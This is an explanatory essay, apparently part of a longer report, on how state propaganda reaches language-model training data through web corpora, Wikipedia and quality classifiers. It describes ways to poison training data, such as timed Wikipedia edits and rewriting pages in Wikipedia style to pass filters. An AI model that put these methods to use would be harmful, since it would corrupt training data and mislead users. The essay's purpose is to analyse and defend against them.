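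The comparison with Wikipedia also poses a difficulty for the thesis. Pages on Chinese Wikipedia's own domain make up only 0.0402% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, and about 41 times as many documents match state-coordinated text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own domain, and deduplication may have kept another site's copy of an entry and dropped the original. Waight and colleagues therefore also matched 745,640 Wikipedia entries by wording and found matches in 0.13% of the documents, which is still about 12 times fewer than match state-coordinated text. A developer can narrow that gap by repeating Wikipedia in training, but it is a large gap to close.

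### Whether models learn the wording

To test whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had seen the same kind of text, Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of the state-coordinated articles. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if the normalised edit distance between the two was below 0.4, which roughly means that fewer than 40% of the characters had to change.

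Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases this way. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Many of the published examples from the state texts are slogans, such as one calling on people to follow Xi Jinping Thought and strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". Many of the ordinary ones are disclaimers that reposting an article doesn't imply agreement with it.

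Slogans like these appear all over the Chinese web, so a model could complete one without having been trained on scripted newspaper articles. Waight and colleagues also tested the models on three-sentence passages drawn at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these as well, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data. Neither test shows which websites the articles came from.

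Memorising slogans matters little unless it also changes what a model says about politics. To test whether it does, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same period, and on general web text from CulturaX. They then gave every version the same English training in following instructions and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether the new model's answer or the original's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

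If the added training text had no effect, the new model would win about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of the time on questions asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also pushed answers in the government's favour, but less. The other state-controlled news covered similar events, so subject matter alone can't explain the difference, and the way the scripts were written probably matters. The training seems to have changed the framing of answers more than it added new facts. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text both said yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said no, and that China's socialist system is a form of democracy.

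The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. The paper's supplement includes a repeat with the newer Llama 3.1.

In one respect, the experiment exaggerates the propaganda's likely effect. Training data affects a model more strongly when it comes last, and here the Chinese documents came at the end of pretraining, with no other text mixed in. In commercial training, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues present the result as showing a plausible mechanism, which seems right, but it doesn't show that 6,400 documents would be enough to shift GPT or Claude.

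Their remaining studies test for the same pattern in commercial models. In late 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, against 52.8%, close to chance, on questions about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was between 69% and 88% for four GPT and Claude models. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

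The final study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more favorably models tended to describe its government in the local language compared with English. Other things could produce this correlation. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, and censorship removes criticism without adding propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and base their case on all six supporting the same conclusion.

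### Why blocklists miss laundered text

A blocklist filters by web address, so it misses text that has been copied to an address not on the list. The Pravda network exists partly to make such copies. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how they let sanctioned Russian outlets keep reaching foreign readers. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024, and the European Union sanctioned the company behind it, Tigerweb, in 2025. A developer who blocked RT in 2023 would still have collected RT stories from the Pravda sites. One who blocks the Pravda sites today will still collect whatever the blogs and newspapers in ISD's sample took from them. Blocking a sender's site also doesn't stop a developer from collecting its press releases through a wire service, even when the text names the sender.

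The Chinese data give a rough idea of how poorly a domain blocklist can perform. Dropping every document on the government and news domains that Waight and colleagues knew about would remove 12.2% of the matching text, but it would also delete 7.64% of all Chinese documents. If the match rate is about the same in the part of the corpus with usable addresses, only around one in 38 of the deleted documents would have contained any matching text. Most of the deleted documents would be ordinary government notices and news stories.

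Filtering by wording would work better on this material than filtering by web address. A developer with a copy of the scripted articles could run the same five-word comparison and drop the matches, whatever site they appeared on. But this only works for copied text, so it would miss translations and summaries that Wikipedia volunteers write in their own words.

The Latvian company Tilde tried filtering its training data by subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, trained largely on public web corpora, including CulturaX and FineWeb-2. Tilde first used blocklists of propaganda domains, like those Latvia's media regulator publishes, but still found Russian text with strongly anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data.

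Bergmanis and colleagues sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups documents by the words they tend to share. They then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Because the method ignores where a page came from, it can catch propaganda republished on a site that a blocklist doesn't cover. But it would probably also remove an article by an exiled Russian journalist about the bombing of Kharkiv, since that article uses much the same vocabulary as an RT article denying it. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show how much propaganda was removed.

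Another drawback is that a model trained on little Russian text about the war has little information to check a false claim against when one appears in another language or in a search result. This filter also applied just to the Russian text, so only the blocklists or the general checks for spam and poor writing could have removed a Latvian or English page that repeats the Karsmunde story.

### What Wikipedia's editors can undo

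Unlike a web corpus, Wikipedia has volunteers who can remove bad claims, and the 86 blocked accounts show that they do catch manipulators. Volunteers can also act against an entire source, in two ways described on Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. If a site is on the spam blacklist, anyone who tries to add a link to it gets an error message, and the edit doesn't go through. If editors have only "deprecated" a source after a public discussion, people can still add links to it.

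Editors usually reserve the blacklist for spam, so a propaganda site doesn't automatically qualify. Each language edition also makes most of its own decisions, and only 133 of the 1,907 links (about 7%) were on the English edition. If English-speaking editors deprecated the network, that would not affect the 1,502 links on the Russian and Ukrainian editions. A global blacklist covers every edition, but someone has to list the domains, and the links found in 2025 went to 162 different sites.

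There seems to be no published follow-up to the 2025 count, so it isn't known how many of the links editors have since removed. Finding out would be fairly easy, because CheckFirst put its data on GitHub and Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages. Anyone could check whether each link is still there and, more usefully, whether the sentence it supported is too.

A claim can stay on a page after its citation is removed. An editor who notices the Pravda footnote in the Karsmunde entry may delete it but leave the sentence in place, with a tag asking for a better source. The tag helps human readers by warning them, but the edit changes almost nothing for a model, because the model learns from the sentence. Deleting the footnote may also make the next clean-up harder, since a search for Pravda addresses will no longer find the page.

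It would be better to keep the link out in the first place, because once Common Crawl has saved the sentence, a later correction doesn't change the archived copy, and developers go on using old snapshots, as FineWeb's makers did. ISD offers a free browser extension that warns people when they open a page on the network. It might have helped the volunteer, provided she had installed it and the fake outlet was on its list.

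## How training mixes repeat Wikipedia and other curated sources

Suppose the false sentence about Karsmunde's wells is still on Wikipedia when an AI developer downloads the encyclopedia. The pretraining mix then determines how many times the model trains on that sentence. The Karsmunde calculation assumed five times, which was a made-up number, but anyone can work out the real one for a model whose developer has published its mix:

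> passes over a source = the source's share of the mix × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

In one pass, or epoch, the model trains on everything in the source once. In half a pass, it trains on only about half of the source.

### Older mixes

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the length of training and each source's size and share of the mix. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and 3% of them, or 9 billion, came from English Wikipedia. Wikipedia held about 3 billion tokens, so the model made about three passes over it. The paper reports 3.4, presumably because the printed share and size are rounded. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the mix but held 410 billion tokens, so it got only 0.44 passes. The model therefore trained on a Wikipedia sentence nearly eight times as often as on a sentence from a web page that had passed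 the filters.

OpenAI deliberately sampled the sources it considered better more often, accepting that this would cause a little overfitting (learning particular texts too closely). WebText2, a collection of web pages that made up 22% of the mix, also got 2.9 passes. *The Pile* (2021) explains that the original WebText used Reddit upvotes to judge which linked pages were worth including. A propaganda article that did well on Reddit may therefore have got almost as many passes as a Wikipedia article.

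The Pile, a public training corpus drawn from 22 sources, includes English Wikipedia three times for every copy of its Common Crawl portion. Meta's first LLaMA models used Wikipedia in 20 languages, which made up 4.5% of their training tokens. According to *LLaMA* (2023), a run of 1.4 trillion tokens made 2.45 passes over Wikipedia and a single pass over most other text. Some runs stopped at 1 trillion tokens with the same shares, so they made about 1.75 passes over Wikipedia.

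Other developers were warier of repetition. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) explains that DeepMind set Wikipedia's share of Gopher's training mix at 2% to make one full pass through it. Google chose the shares for its GLaM model partly to avoid oversampling small sources such as Wikipedia, but it still accepted a fair amount of repetition. *GLaM* (2021) lists Wikipedia with 3 billion tokens and a 6% share, which means one pass for every 50 billion tokens of training, or six passes in a run as long as GPT-3's.

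### Recent mixes

Training runs have since grown to many trillions of tokens, while English Wikipedia still has between 4 and 10 billion (depending on how a developer extracts the text), so its share was bound to fall. In a run of 5.93 trillion tokens, keeping the 3% share it had in GPT-3's training mix would take about 48 passes through Wikipedia, and the benefit of repeating a document drops off quickly after the first few.

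The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, of which training used 2.51 billion. That is 0.04% of the training mix and about 0.68 passes over the collection. More than a third of the entries never appeared in pretraining. The Common Crawl pool got about 0.55 passes, so Wikipedia got about 1.2 times as many passes as Common Crawl, down from nearly eight times as many in GPT-3.

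The 0.55 is an average, and the number of passes varied widely from page to page. The institute sorted web pages by topic and quality score, discarded the low scorers and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A top-scoring web page could therefore get ten times as many passes as an average Wikipedia entry.

Olmo 3 still upweights some curated sources. Training made about 4.5 passes over its mathematical web pages, about 3 over its code and about 2.4 over its scientific papers in LaTeX. To choose the shares, the institute trained many tiny models on different mixes and tested them on benchmarks that leaned towards science, mathematics and code. It then searched for the mix predicted to do best, with repeats limited to roughly four to seven. The institute also argues that a small source, however good, can't make much difference in pretraining and belongs in a later stage.

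A German consortium made the opposite choice for Soofi S, a German-English model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) lists every source with its planned number of passes. English Wikipedia, at about 10 billion tokens, was assigned five, the same number as in the Karsmunde example. The actual number was about 4.3, because the main training phase used only 20 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens prepared for it. Even with this repetition, Wikipedia made up only 0.2% of the mix.

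| Mix | Wikipedia's share | Passes over Wikipedia | Passes over web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| The Pile, 2021 | 1.53% | 3 | 1 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | 4.5% | 2.45 | About 1 |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 0.04% | 0.68 | 0.55 on average, up to 7 for the best pages |
| Soofi S, 2026 (planned, English) | 0.2% | 5 | 3 for the best unaltered pages, 1 for the next tier, 0 below that |

At least one recent developer upweights Wikipedia, but only slightly more than good web pages. In Soofi's training mix, English Wikipedia got five passes and the best English web pages got three. German Wikipedia got only two passes, while German pages in the top tenth of a large web corpus, ranked by educational quality, got 8.4. The consortium had far less good German text than English text, so it repeated what it had. A false claim on a high-scoring German news site would have been repeated about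 four times as often as the same claim on German Wikipedia.

Other recent mixes also repeat some sources more than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of 23.8 trillion tokens that made an average of 1.51 passes over English web text, 2.11 over science and mathematics text, and 2.32 over code. It does not list Wikipedia separately. For the openly licensed corpus described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), researchers trained a small model on each source to see which ones it learned most from, and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. They then repeated many sources six times, including web pages under Creative Commons licences.

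This weakens one argument for the thesis. In GPT-3, being on Wikipedia gave text a large advantage that came directly from the training mix. In recent open models, that advantage is modest or has disappeared, and web pages that classifiers score highly get a similar boost, so how classifiers pick those pages matters more than it used to.

### What developers don't publish

This arithmetic isn't possible for GPT, Claude or Gemini because their developers don't publish how long they train their models, Wikipedia's share of the training mix, how often they repeat it, or how much text they generate from it. The thesis's claim about upweighting is therefore an inference from older and smaller models.

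Models with downloadable weights are only a little better documented. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 such models or model groups against 24 disclosure criteria. None of the 27 that release little beyond their weights met the criterion on what kinds of sources make up the data, and only three of the 14 more open ones did. The criterion is demanding, since even the first LLaMA failed it despite publishing its shares by source, but Meta published less about LLaMA's successors. The model card in *Llama 2* (2023) mentions only 2 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta changed the mix during training, adding mathematics, non-English text and newer web pages and cutting data it had found to be poor. Unlike the first LLaMA paper, it doesn't break the mix down by named source. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab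 tested for memorised propaganda, is one of these models, so nobody outside Meta can say how many passes it made over Wikipedia or over press releases.

A published breakdown of a training mix may not show how much of it is Wikipedia. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives percentages for each training stage but groups encyclopedias with news and articles in a row called "Etc."

When a training mix is undisclosed, researchers have to guess how much of it is Wikipedia. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) assumes one part Wikipedia to four parts web text when estimating how often certain rare tokens appear in training. In Olmo 3, the ratio is about one to 1,800. The assumption may be harmless for counting tokens, but it would badly mislead anyone using it to estimate exposure to propaganda.

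Developers also share collections, so what goes into one collection can affect several models. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train one 2026 model come from collections released by the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Another model, Soofi S, gets most of its web pages and code from the same collections. If these collections contain a false claim and one developer filters it out, the claim remains in the other developers' data.

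### Copies, rewrites and licensed text

A Wikipedia entry can also reach the mix more than once because other websites copy it. In the Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, about three times as many documents matched the wording of Wikipedia entries as came from Wikipedia's own domain, although some of the matches may be text that Wikipedia itself copied.

Deduplication removes many of these copies. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute deleted exact duplicates, then near-duplicates on different domains, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more inside otherwise different pages. The second step would remove a complete mirror of the Karsmunde entry, but a travel blog that quotes only the sentence about the wells would remain, because that sentence is much shorter than 500 bytes. Short quotations in original articles are therefore more likely than full mirrors to increase the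 number of times a claim appears in the training data.

Developers increasingly add to the Wikipedia text in their training mixes by having a language model rewrite it. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a short "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens. Of these, 3 billion were reading-comprehension questions and answers that another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had written about Wikipedia passages. Olmo 3 trained on more of this Wikipedia-derived text than it had on Wikipedia itself in all of pretraining. The text also came late in training, when memorisation tends to be strongest, according to Olmo 3's developer.

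Rewriting can make a false claim look more certain. The Karsmunde entry says that local media *reported* contamination. A question-writing model might turn this into "What contaminated the town's wells?", with the answer "Fuel from a nearby depot", which drops the attribution to local media and any "citation needed" tag. No study seems to have measured how often this happens, but it would be easy to check because the institute releases its data.

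Soofi's mix also includes encyclopedic text rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. These rewrites belong to an NVIDIA collection that supplied 5.9% of the main phase, about 27 times English Wikipedia's share. The collection also contains synthetic mathematics and competition problems, and Droste and colleagues don't say how much of it is encyclopedic.

Licensed text is another curated source. Soofi S used a commercial archive of 916 German newspapers and trade publications, with 193 million articles from 2010 to 2025. The archive got two passes and contributed about 300 billion tokens, more than five times as many as English and German Wikipedia together. Newspapers print agency reports and press releases, so an archive like this can carry a state's claims into a model. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, sells companies a feed of its articles through Wikimedia Enterprise. The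 feed gives developers newer, cleaner text, but it doesn't add passes unless they also raise Wikipedia's share of the training mix.

### Whether removing Wikipedia matters

If repetition makes a model absorb Wikipedia, a model trained without Wikipedia should know less. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested this with models of 1.5 billion parameters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained one model on the full Pile and others on the Pile with one type of source removed, then gave each model further training on question answering. They compared the models on 27 sets of questions, some based on Wikipedia. The table shows how the other models' results differed from those of the model trained on the full Pile.

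| Source removed | Share of data removed | Change on Wikipedia questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and chat | 1% | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Legal text | 9% | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −4.8 |

Removing Wikipedia hardly changed the average. Even on questions about Wikipedia's own content, it hurt performance less than removing legal text did. But it hurt performance on those questions about five times as much as removing Common Crawl did, per percentage point of data removed. Removing social media hurt just as much by that measure, so the measure probably shows nothing specific to encyclopedias. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of a point or so may well be noise.

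One suggested explanation for a similar result with academic papers is that large, varied sources cover the same subjects. This probably applies to Wikipedia too. A fact on Wikipedia is usually on many other pages as well, so a model can learn it without Wikipedia.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the thesis, though. Many of the question sets include the answer in a passage, so they measure reading more than memory. The extra training on question answering may also have masked gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers removed Wikipedia altogether, but testing the multiplier would require comparing one pass with three or five. Most importantly, the tests used ordinary facts, whereas the Karsmunde claim appears on Wikipedia and in very few other places. Removing Wikipedia would remove nearly all exposure to a claim like that.

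Evidence from adding Wikipedia is also limited. The Allen Institute trained a partly trained model on another 10 billion tokens, once with only ordinary web text and once with 4.2 billion tokens of the Wikipedia questions and answers mixed in. The second version scored nearly two points higher on a group of question-answering benchmarks, but the gains were mainly in reading comprehension.

Comparing finished models doesn't support repeating Wikipedia either. Soofi S was trained on several passes over Wikipedia and Olmo 3 on less than one, yet the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 does better on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. This can't show that repetition is useless, because the models differ in many other ways, including how many parameters they use for each token. But it does suggest that other things matter more for general knowledge.

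### Old snapshots of Wikipedia

Developers usually take Wikipedia from a dump, a file containing the whole encyclopedia as it stood when the dump was made. A false sentence ends up in the dump if it is on the page at that moment, no matter how long it stays there.

Old Wikipedia dumps stay in use for a long time. The first LLaMA used dumps from mid-2022. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 with web pages running to the end of 2024, but its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023. That text comes from Dolma, the corpus built for the first OLMo model. *OLMo* (2024) reports that Wikipedia supplied 3.7 billion of Dolma's tokens. A falsehood that editors removed in April 2023 could therefore have gone into several generations of models.

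The delay can also keep a falsehood out. The Karsmunde sentence cites an article from 2024, so it would have been too late for Olmo 3's Wikipedia dump. It could still have come in through Common Crawl, which also saves Wikipedia pages. When the institute found near-identical pages there, it kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a corrected entry should usually replace the uncorrected one. But if a mirror site still showed the old text and the crawler visited it last, the same rule could keep the uncorrected version.

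*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) studies an attacker who briefly changes Wikipedia pages so that a dump of the site records the changes before editors undo them. The paper's conference reviewers concluded that this attack and another on web-page datasets could corrupt a substantial fraction of a dataset at reasonable cost. For Wikipedia, this assumes that the edits are live when the dump is made and that the developer uses that dump without further checks. The paper is not evidence that a state has carried out such an attack.

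A propagandist may not need good timing. The attack is designed for edits that volunteers quickly revert, but a plausible sentence with a footnote in a thin entry about a small town can stay up for years and appear in every dump made in that time. The paper also proposes inexpensive defences against the timed attack. A developer could go further by comparing two dumps made several months apart and leaving out sentences that editors had since removed. This would catch vandalism and some corrected propaganda, but it would also drop some harmless text that editors had merely rewritten, and it would not catch the Karsmunde sentence until somebody noticed it.

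## How quality filters modelled on Wikipedia choose web pages

The fake Baltic outlet's article and any newspaper, aggregator or press-release page that repeats it must pass a quality filter to enter the training mix. The Karsmunde entry is exempt because it arrives in a Wikipedia dump.

### How a quality classifier works

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's simple filter for GPT-3 from the company's description. They first gathered examples of good text: 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and an open copy of WebText, the set of web pages that did well on Reddit. For contrast, they took 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages. Nobody had judged those pages to be bad, and some are surely fine.

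Training then gives every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, a weight. The weight is positive if the word is more typical of the good pile and negative if it is more typical of the random one. The score of a new page is:

> score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ measures how often the first word or word pair occurs in the page, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. The score, between 0 and 1, estimates the chance that the page came from the good pile. The replica correctly sorted 91.7% of unseen text.

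If the sum in the brackets is 2 for the Karsmunde article, which is full of phrases like "municipal officials said", the article scores about 0.88. A page of phone listings with a sum of −3 scores about 0.05. The developer can drop every page below a cutoff or, as OpenAI did, pick pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be picked.

None of these steps uses the page's address or compares its claims with anything else. If the outlet had reported that the depot was safe, its article would have scored about the same.

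### Filters built on Wikipedia

CCNet, a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl that also dates from 2020, doesn't need a pile of random pages. It uses a small language model trained only on Wikipedia, which predicts each word of a page from the four words before it. The page's score is its perplexity:

> perplexity = e^−(average log-probability of the page's words)

If the model typically gives the next word a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. A lower number means the page reads more like Wikipedia. Developers rank pages by perplexity and keep the best third or two thirds.

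For the first LLaMA, Meta trained a classifier on pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references, so a high score means roughly that Wikipedia might cite the page. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes a similar classifier, along with slower ones trained on labels that Llama 2 gave to web pages.

A language model learns almost nothing from a Wikipedia footnote that links to a Pravda site, but the footnote could put the linked page among this kind of filter's examples of good text. The effect must be tiny, though, since DFRLab and CheckFirst found only 133 such links among English Wikipedia's millions of references.

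In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) compared what such filters keep. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, used that page to sort the sites into 50 topics, and ran one other page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for language. They then calculated which topics would have the largest share of their pages kept if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages.

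| Filter | Examples of good text | How it selects pages | Topic with the most pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit | Random picks weighted by score | News and media (27%) |
| The Pile | Pages linked from Reddit | Random picks weighted by score | News and media (32%) |
| CCNet | Wikipedia | Best third or two thirds | Law (24%) |
| LLaMA | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Yes or no | News and media (28%) |

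Under three of these four filters, news sites keep about three times the average share of their pages, which is 10%. The examples of good text used to train the filters explain much of this. In the open copy of WebText, Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common sources were the BBC and the *Guardian*, and that 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents. A classifier trained on that text gives high scores to pages that read like a large British or American newspaper, and the English services of RT and Xinhua read much like one.

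In the Karsmunde calculation, filters kept one page in ten. If they keep closer to 30% of news pages, the network's 90 pages produce 0.9 exposures instead of 0.3, and matching the Wikipedia sentence takes about 500 pages instead of 1,500. So these older filters probably helped the direct route if the propaganda looked like news. This is only a rough guide, because Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, on English pages, with a cutoff they chose.

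Filters trained on the same source can also give different results. Lucy and colleagues compared CCNet's perplexity score with a word-weight classifier that used only Wikipedia as its good text, and the two ranked the 50 topics quite differently (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 is full agreement). The classifier favoured universities and film, while the perplexity score favoured law. A propagandist therefore has no single measure of similarity to Wikipedia to aim for.

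### What the scores measure

Gururangan and colleagues used GPT-3's filter to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, to see whose writing it favours. A profile of a graduating student, with her favourite memories and advice for younger pupils, scored 0.001, while an article on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

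They then estimated the effect of each feature in 10,000 opinion pieces, holding the others constant. Pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than pieces about food. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. Pieces from newspapers in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, but those effects were small. Where local house prices were twice as high, for example, scores were one point higher.

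Long political articles in the third person are close to ideal for this filter, and state news agencies produce thousands of them. The subject can affect the score far more than the quality of the writing. When the researchers scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks made little difference, but essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74 and those on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05.

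The closest thing to a test on propaganda is their comparison of 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting with 7,700 from outlets it rates low. They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores, and with that many articles, the test would have detected anything but a small difference. One article from a low-rated outlet claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, and it scored 0.93.

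That result covers only GPT-3's filter and outlets with a poor record on facts, which are not necessarily state media. RT would probably do no worse than those outlets, but nobody seems to have checked.

### From Wikipedia to "educational value"

Wikipedia has since become less common as the standard for good text, because other examples produce better models. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) filtered the same pool of web pages in different ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result with the same recipe. Each classifier kept the top 10% of pages. They averaged each model's scores on 22 benchmark tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

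| Examples of good text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |
| An approximation of GPT-3's mix | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

*DataComp-LM* reports that the team could not properly explore how much scores vary between runs, so the order of the last two may not mean much. But the gap of more than five points between Wikipedia and the instruction-style text is large. The classifier was about as simple as GPT-3's, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the sophistication of the classifier.

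The same team also tried filtering by reputation, using PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it, much as Common Crawl ranks domains. At a smaller scale, keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank gave a score of 26.1, worse than the 27.5 for the same data with no quality model. This complicates the thesis, because if developers judge pages by their text because judging them by links doesn't work, a trusted intermediary's reputation gives it no advantage at this stage. Its pages have to score well like any others, unless the developer adds the source by hand.

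Adding sources by hand may not be worth the trouble either. When the team mixed Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code into their best filtered web text, the average score fell by 1.2 points, although the same mixture had helped with poorly filtered web text.

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face instead had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, because running the large one over trillions of words would cost too much. The rating criteria, reprinted in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), do not mention accuracy. A page gets a point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, more points if it is coherent and fits a school curriculum, and the last point if it is outstanding for teaching children.

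In 2025 and 2026, these two newer approaches were the most common among developers who publish their methods. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list FineWeb-Edu, the DataComp-LM corpus and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC as prominent datasets that rely on classifiers, and include SmolLM3 and EuroLLM among the models that do. The German pages repeated most often in Soofi S's training data were also chosen by ranking pages for educational quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their filters, so they may use something different.

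This change probably makes it harder for ordinary news to pass the filter. A report about contaminated wells in a small town, true or false, isn't much use in a primary school, so it might get only one or two points under FineWeb-Edu's instructions, whoever published it. A page called "The history of Karsmunde", with a paragraph on the depot, could well get three, which is the usual cutoff. If so, the propaganda most likely to pass is background material, such as a tidy explainer claiming that Crimea is historically Russian.

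Olmo 3's recent filter works differently. Its classifier has a separate cutoff for each topic (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026), so a political article doesn't have to score as high as a science lesson.

### Pages recast in Wikipedia style

Although Wikipedia is no longer the usual example of good text, its style may still help a page score well. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

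Rewriting the pages raised their mean FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49 and their NVIDIA scores by about 0.4. One chatty review of a tea with chocolate chips went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite gave it the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and replaced "I" with "a user". A worksheet on binary code that already scored above 4 gained nothing. In a further test on 26 subject areas, with 20,000 pages in each, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area.

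Most pages still scored below the cutoff of 3. The body of the paper reports that 6% moved from rejection to acceptance under FineWeb-Edu's classifier, while the abstract gives about 7%. Under NVIDIA's two classifiers, 7% and 5% did. Either figure for FineWeb-Edu is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text.

Calling this a bias is a little unfair, because the rating instructions give points for coherence and clear writing, and the rewritten pages probably are clearer. The experiment also included no other style for comparison. If Qwen had rewritten the pages as newspaper articles, their scores might have risen just as much, which would mean the classifiers give higher scores to neat machine-written prose in general rather than to Wikipedia's style.

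The ratings that such classifiers imitate may be too generous. Master's students rated 100 pages using the same instructions, with three students rating each page, and gave them 0.77 points less on average than Llama 3.1 70B did. The pages came from those whose scores had shifted most between the two versions, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

A propagandist could do this rewriting before publishing. The Pravda network already machine-translates everything, and adding a step that turns the result into an encyclopedia entry would cost very little. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could use the weakness to get their material past filters, but they give no example of anyone doing so.

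### When developers do the rewriting

AI developers also rewrite web pages to get more use out of poor text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite two earlier projects that paraphrased pages in Wikipedia style, one of them NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. Both rewrote only pages that had already passed a filter, so rewriting didn't let rejected pages in. Neither set explicit rules for how much the rewriting model could change.

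Rewriting could remove the signs that the fake outlet's article on Karsmunde comes from a poor source. The original might have a headline in capitals, some clumsy machine translation and a request to subscribe to a Telegram channel. The rewritten version might start with the heading "Contamination of the Karsmunde water supply" and continue in calm, correct English. It would still contain the false claim, because a good rewriting model keeps the claims it is given and cannot detect that this one is made up.

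The developer's software has then done what the Wikipedia volunteer did by hand, but without an intermediary and without leaving a footnote. Text crawled directly now looks like text that came through an intermediary.

Rewriting doesn't always remove signs of where a claim came from. In the tea example, the rewritten version makes clear that the praise is one user's opinion. But the rewriting model can only keep an attribution that appears in the text, and fake outlets don't disclose that they are fake.

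Rewriting also makes later cleaning harder. The new version shares few phrases with the original, so a developer has to compare pages with known propaganda before rewriting them. Unless the developer stores each page's original address with the new text, a blocklist drawn up later can't be used to remove pages from the listed sites.

### How much propaganda passes

Nobody seems to have published a pass rate for state media or propaganda sites under any of these classifiers. Li and colleagues' WorldStateMedia dataset shows which state media pages were left after FineWeb's rule-based cleaning, but not how many there were before it or how many a quality classifier would keep.

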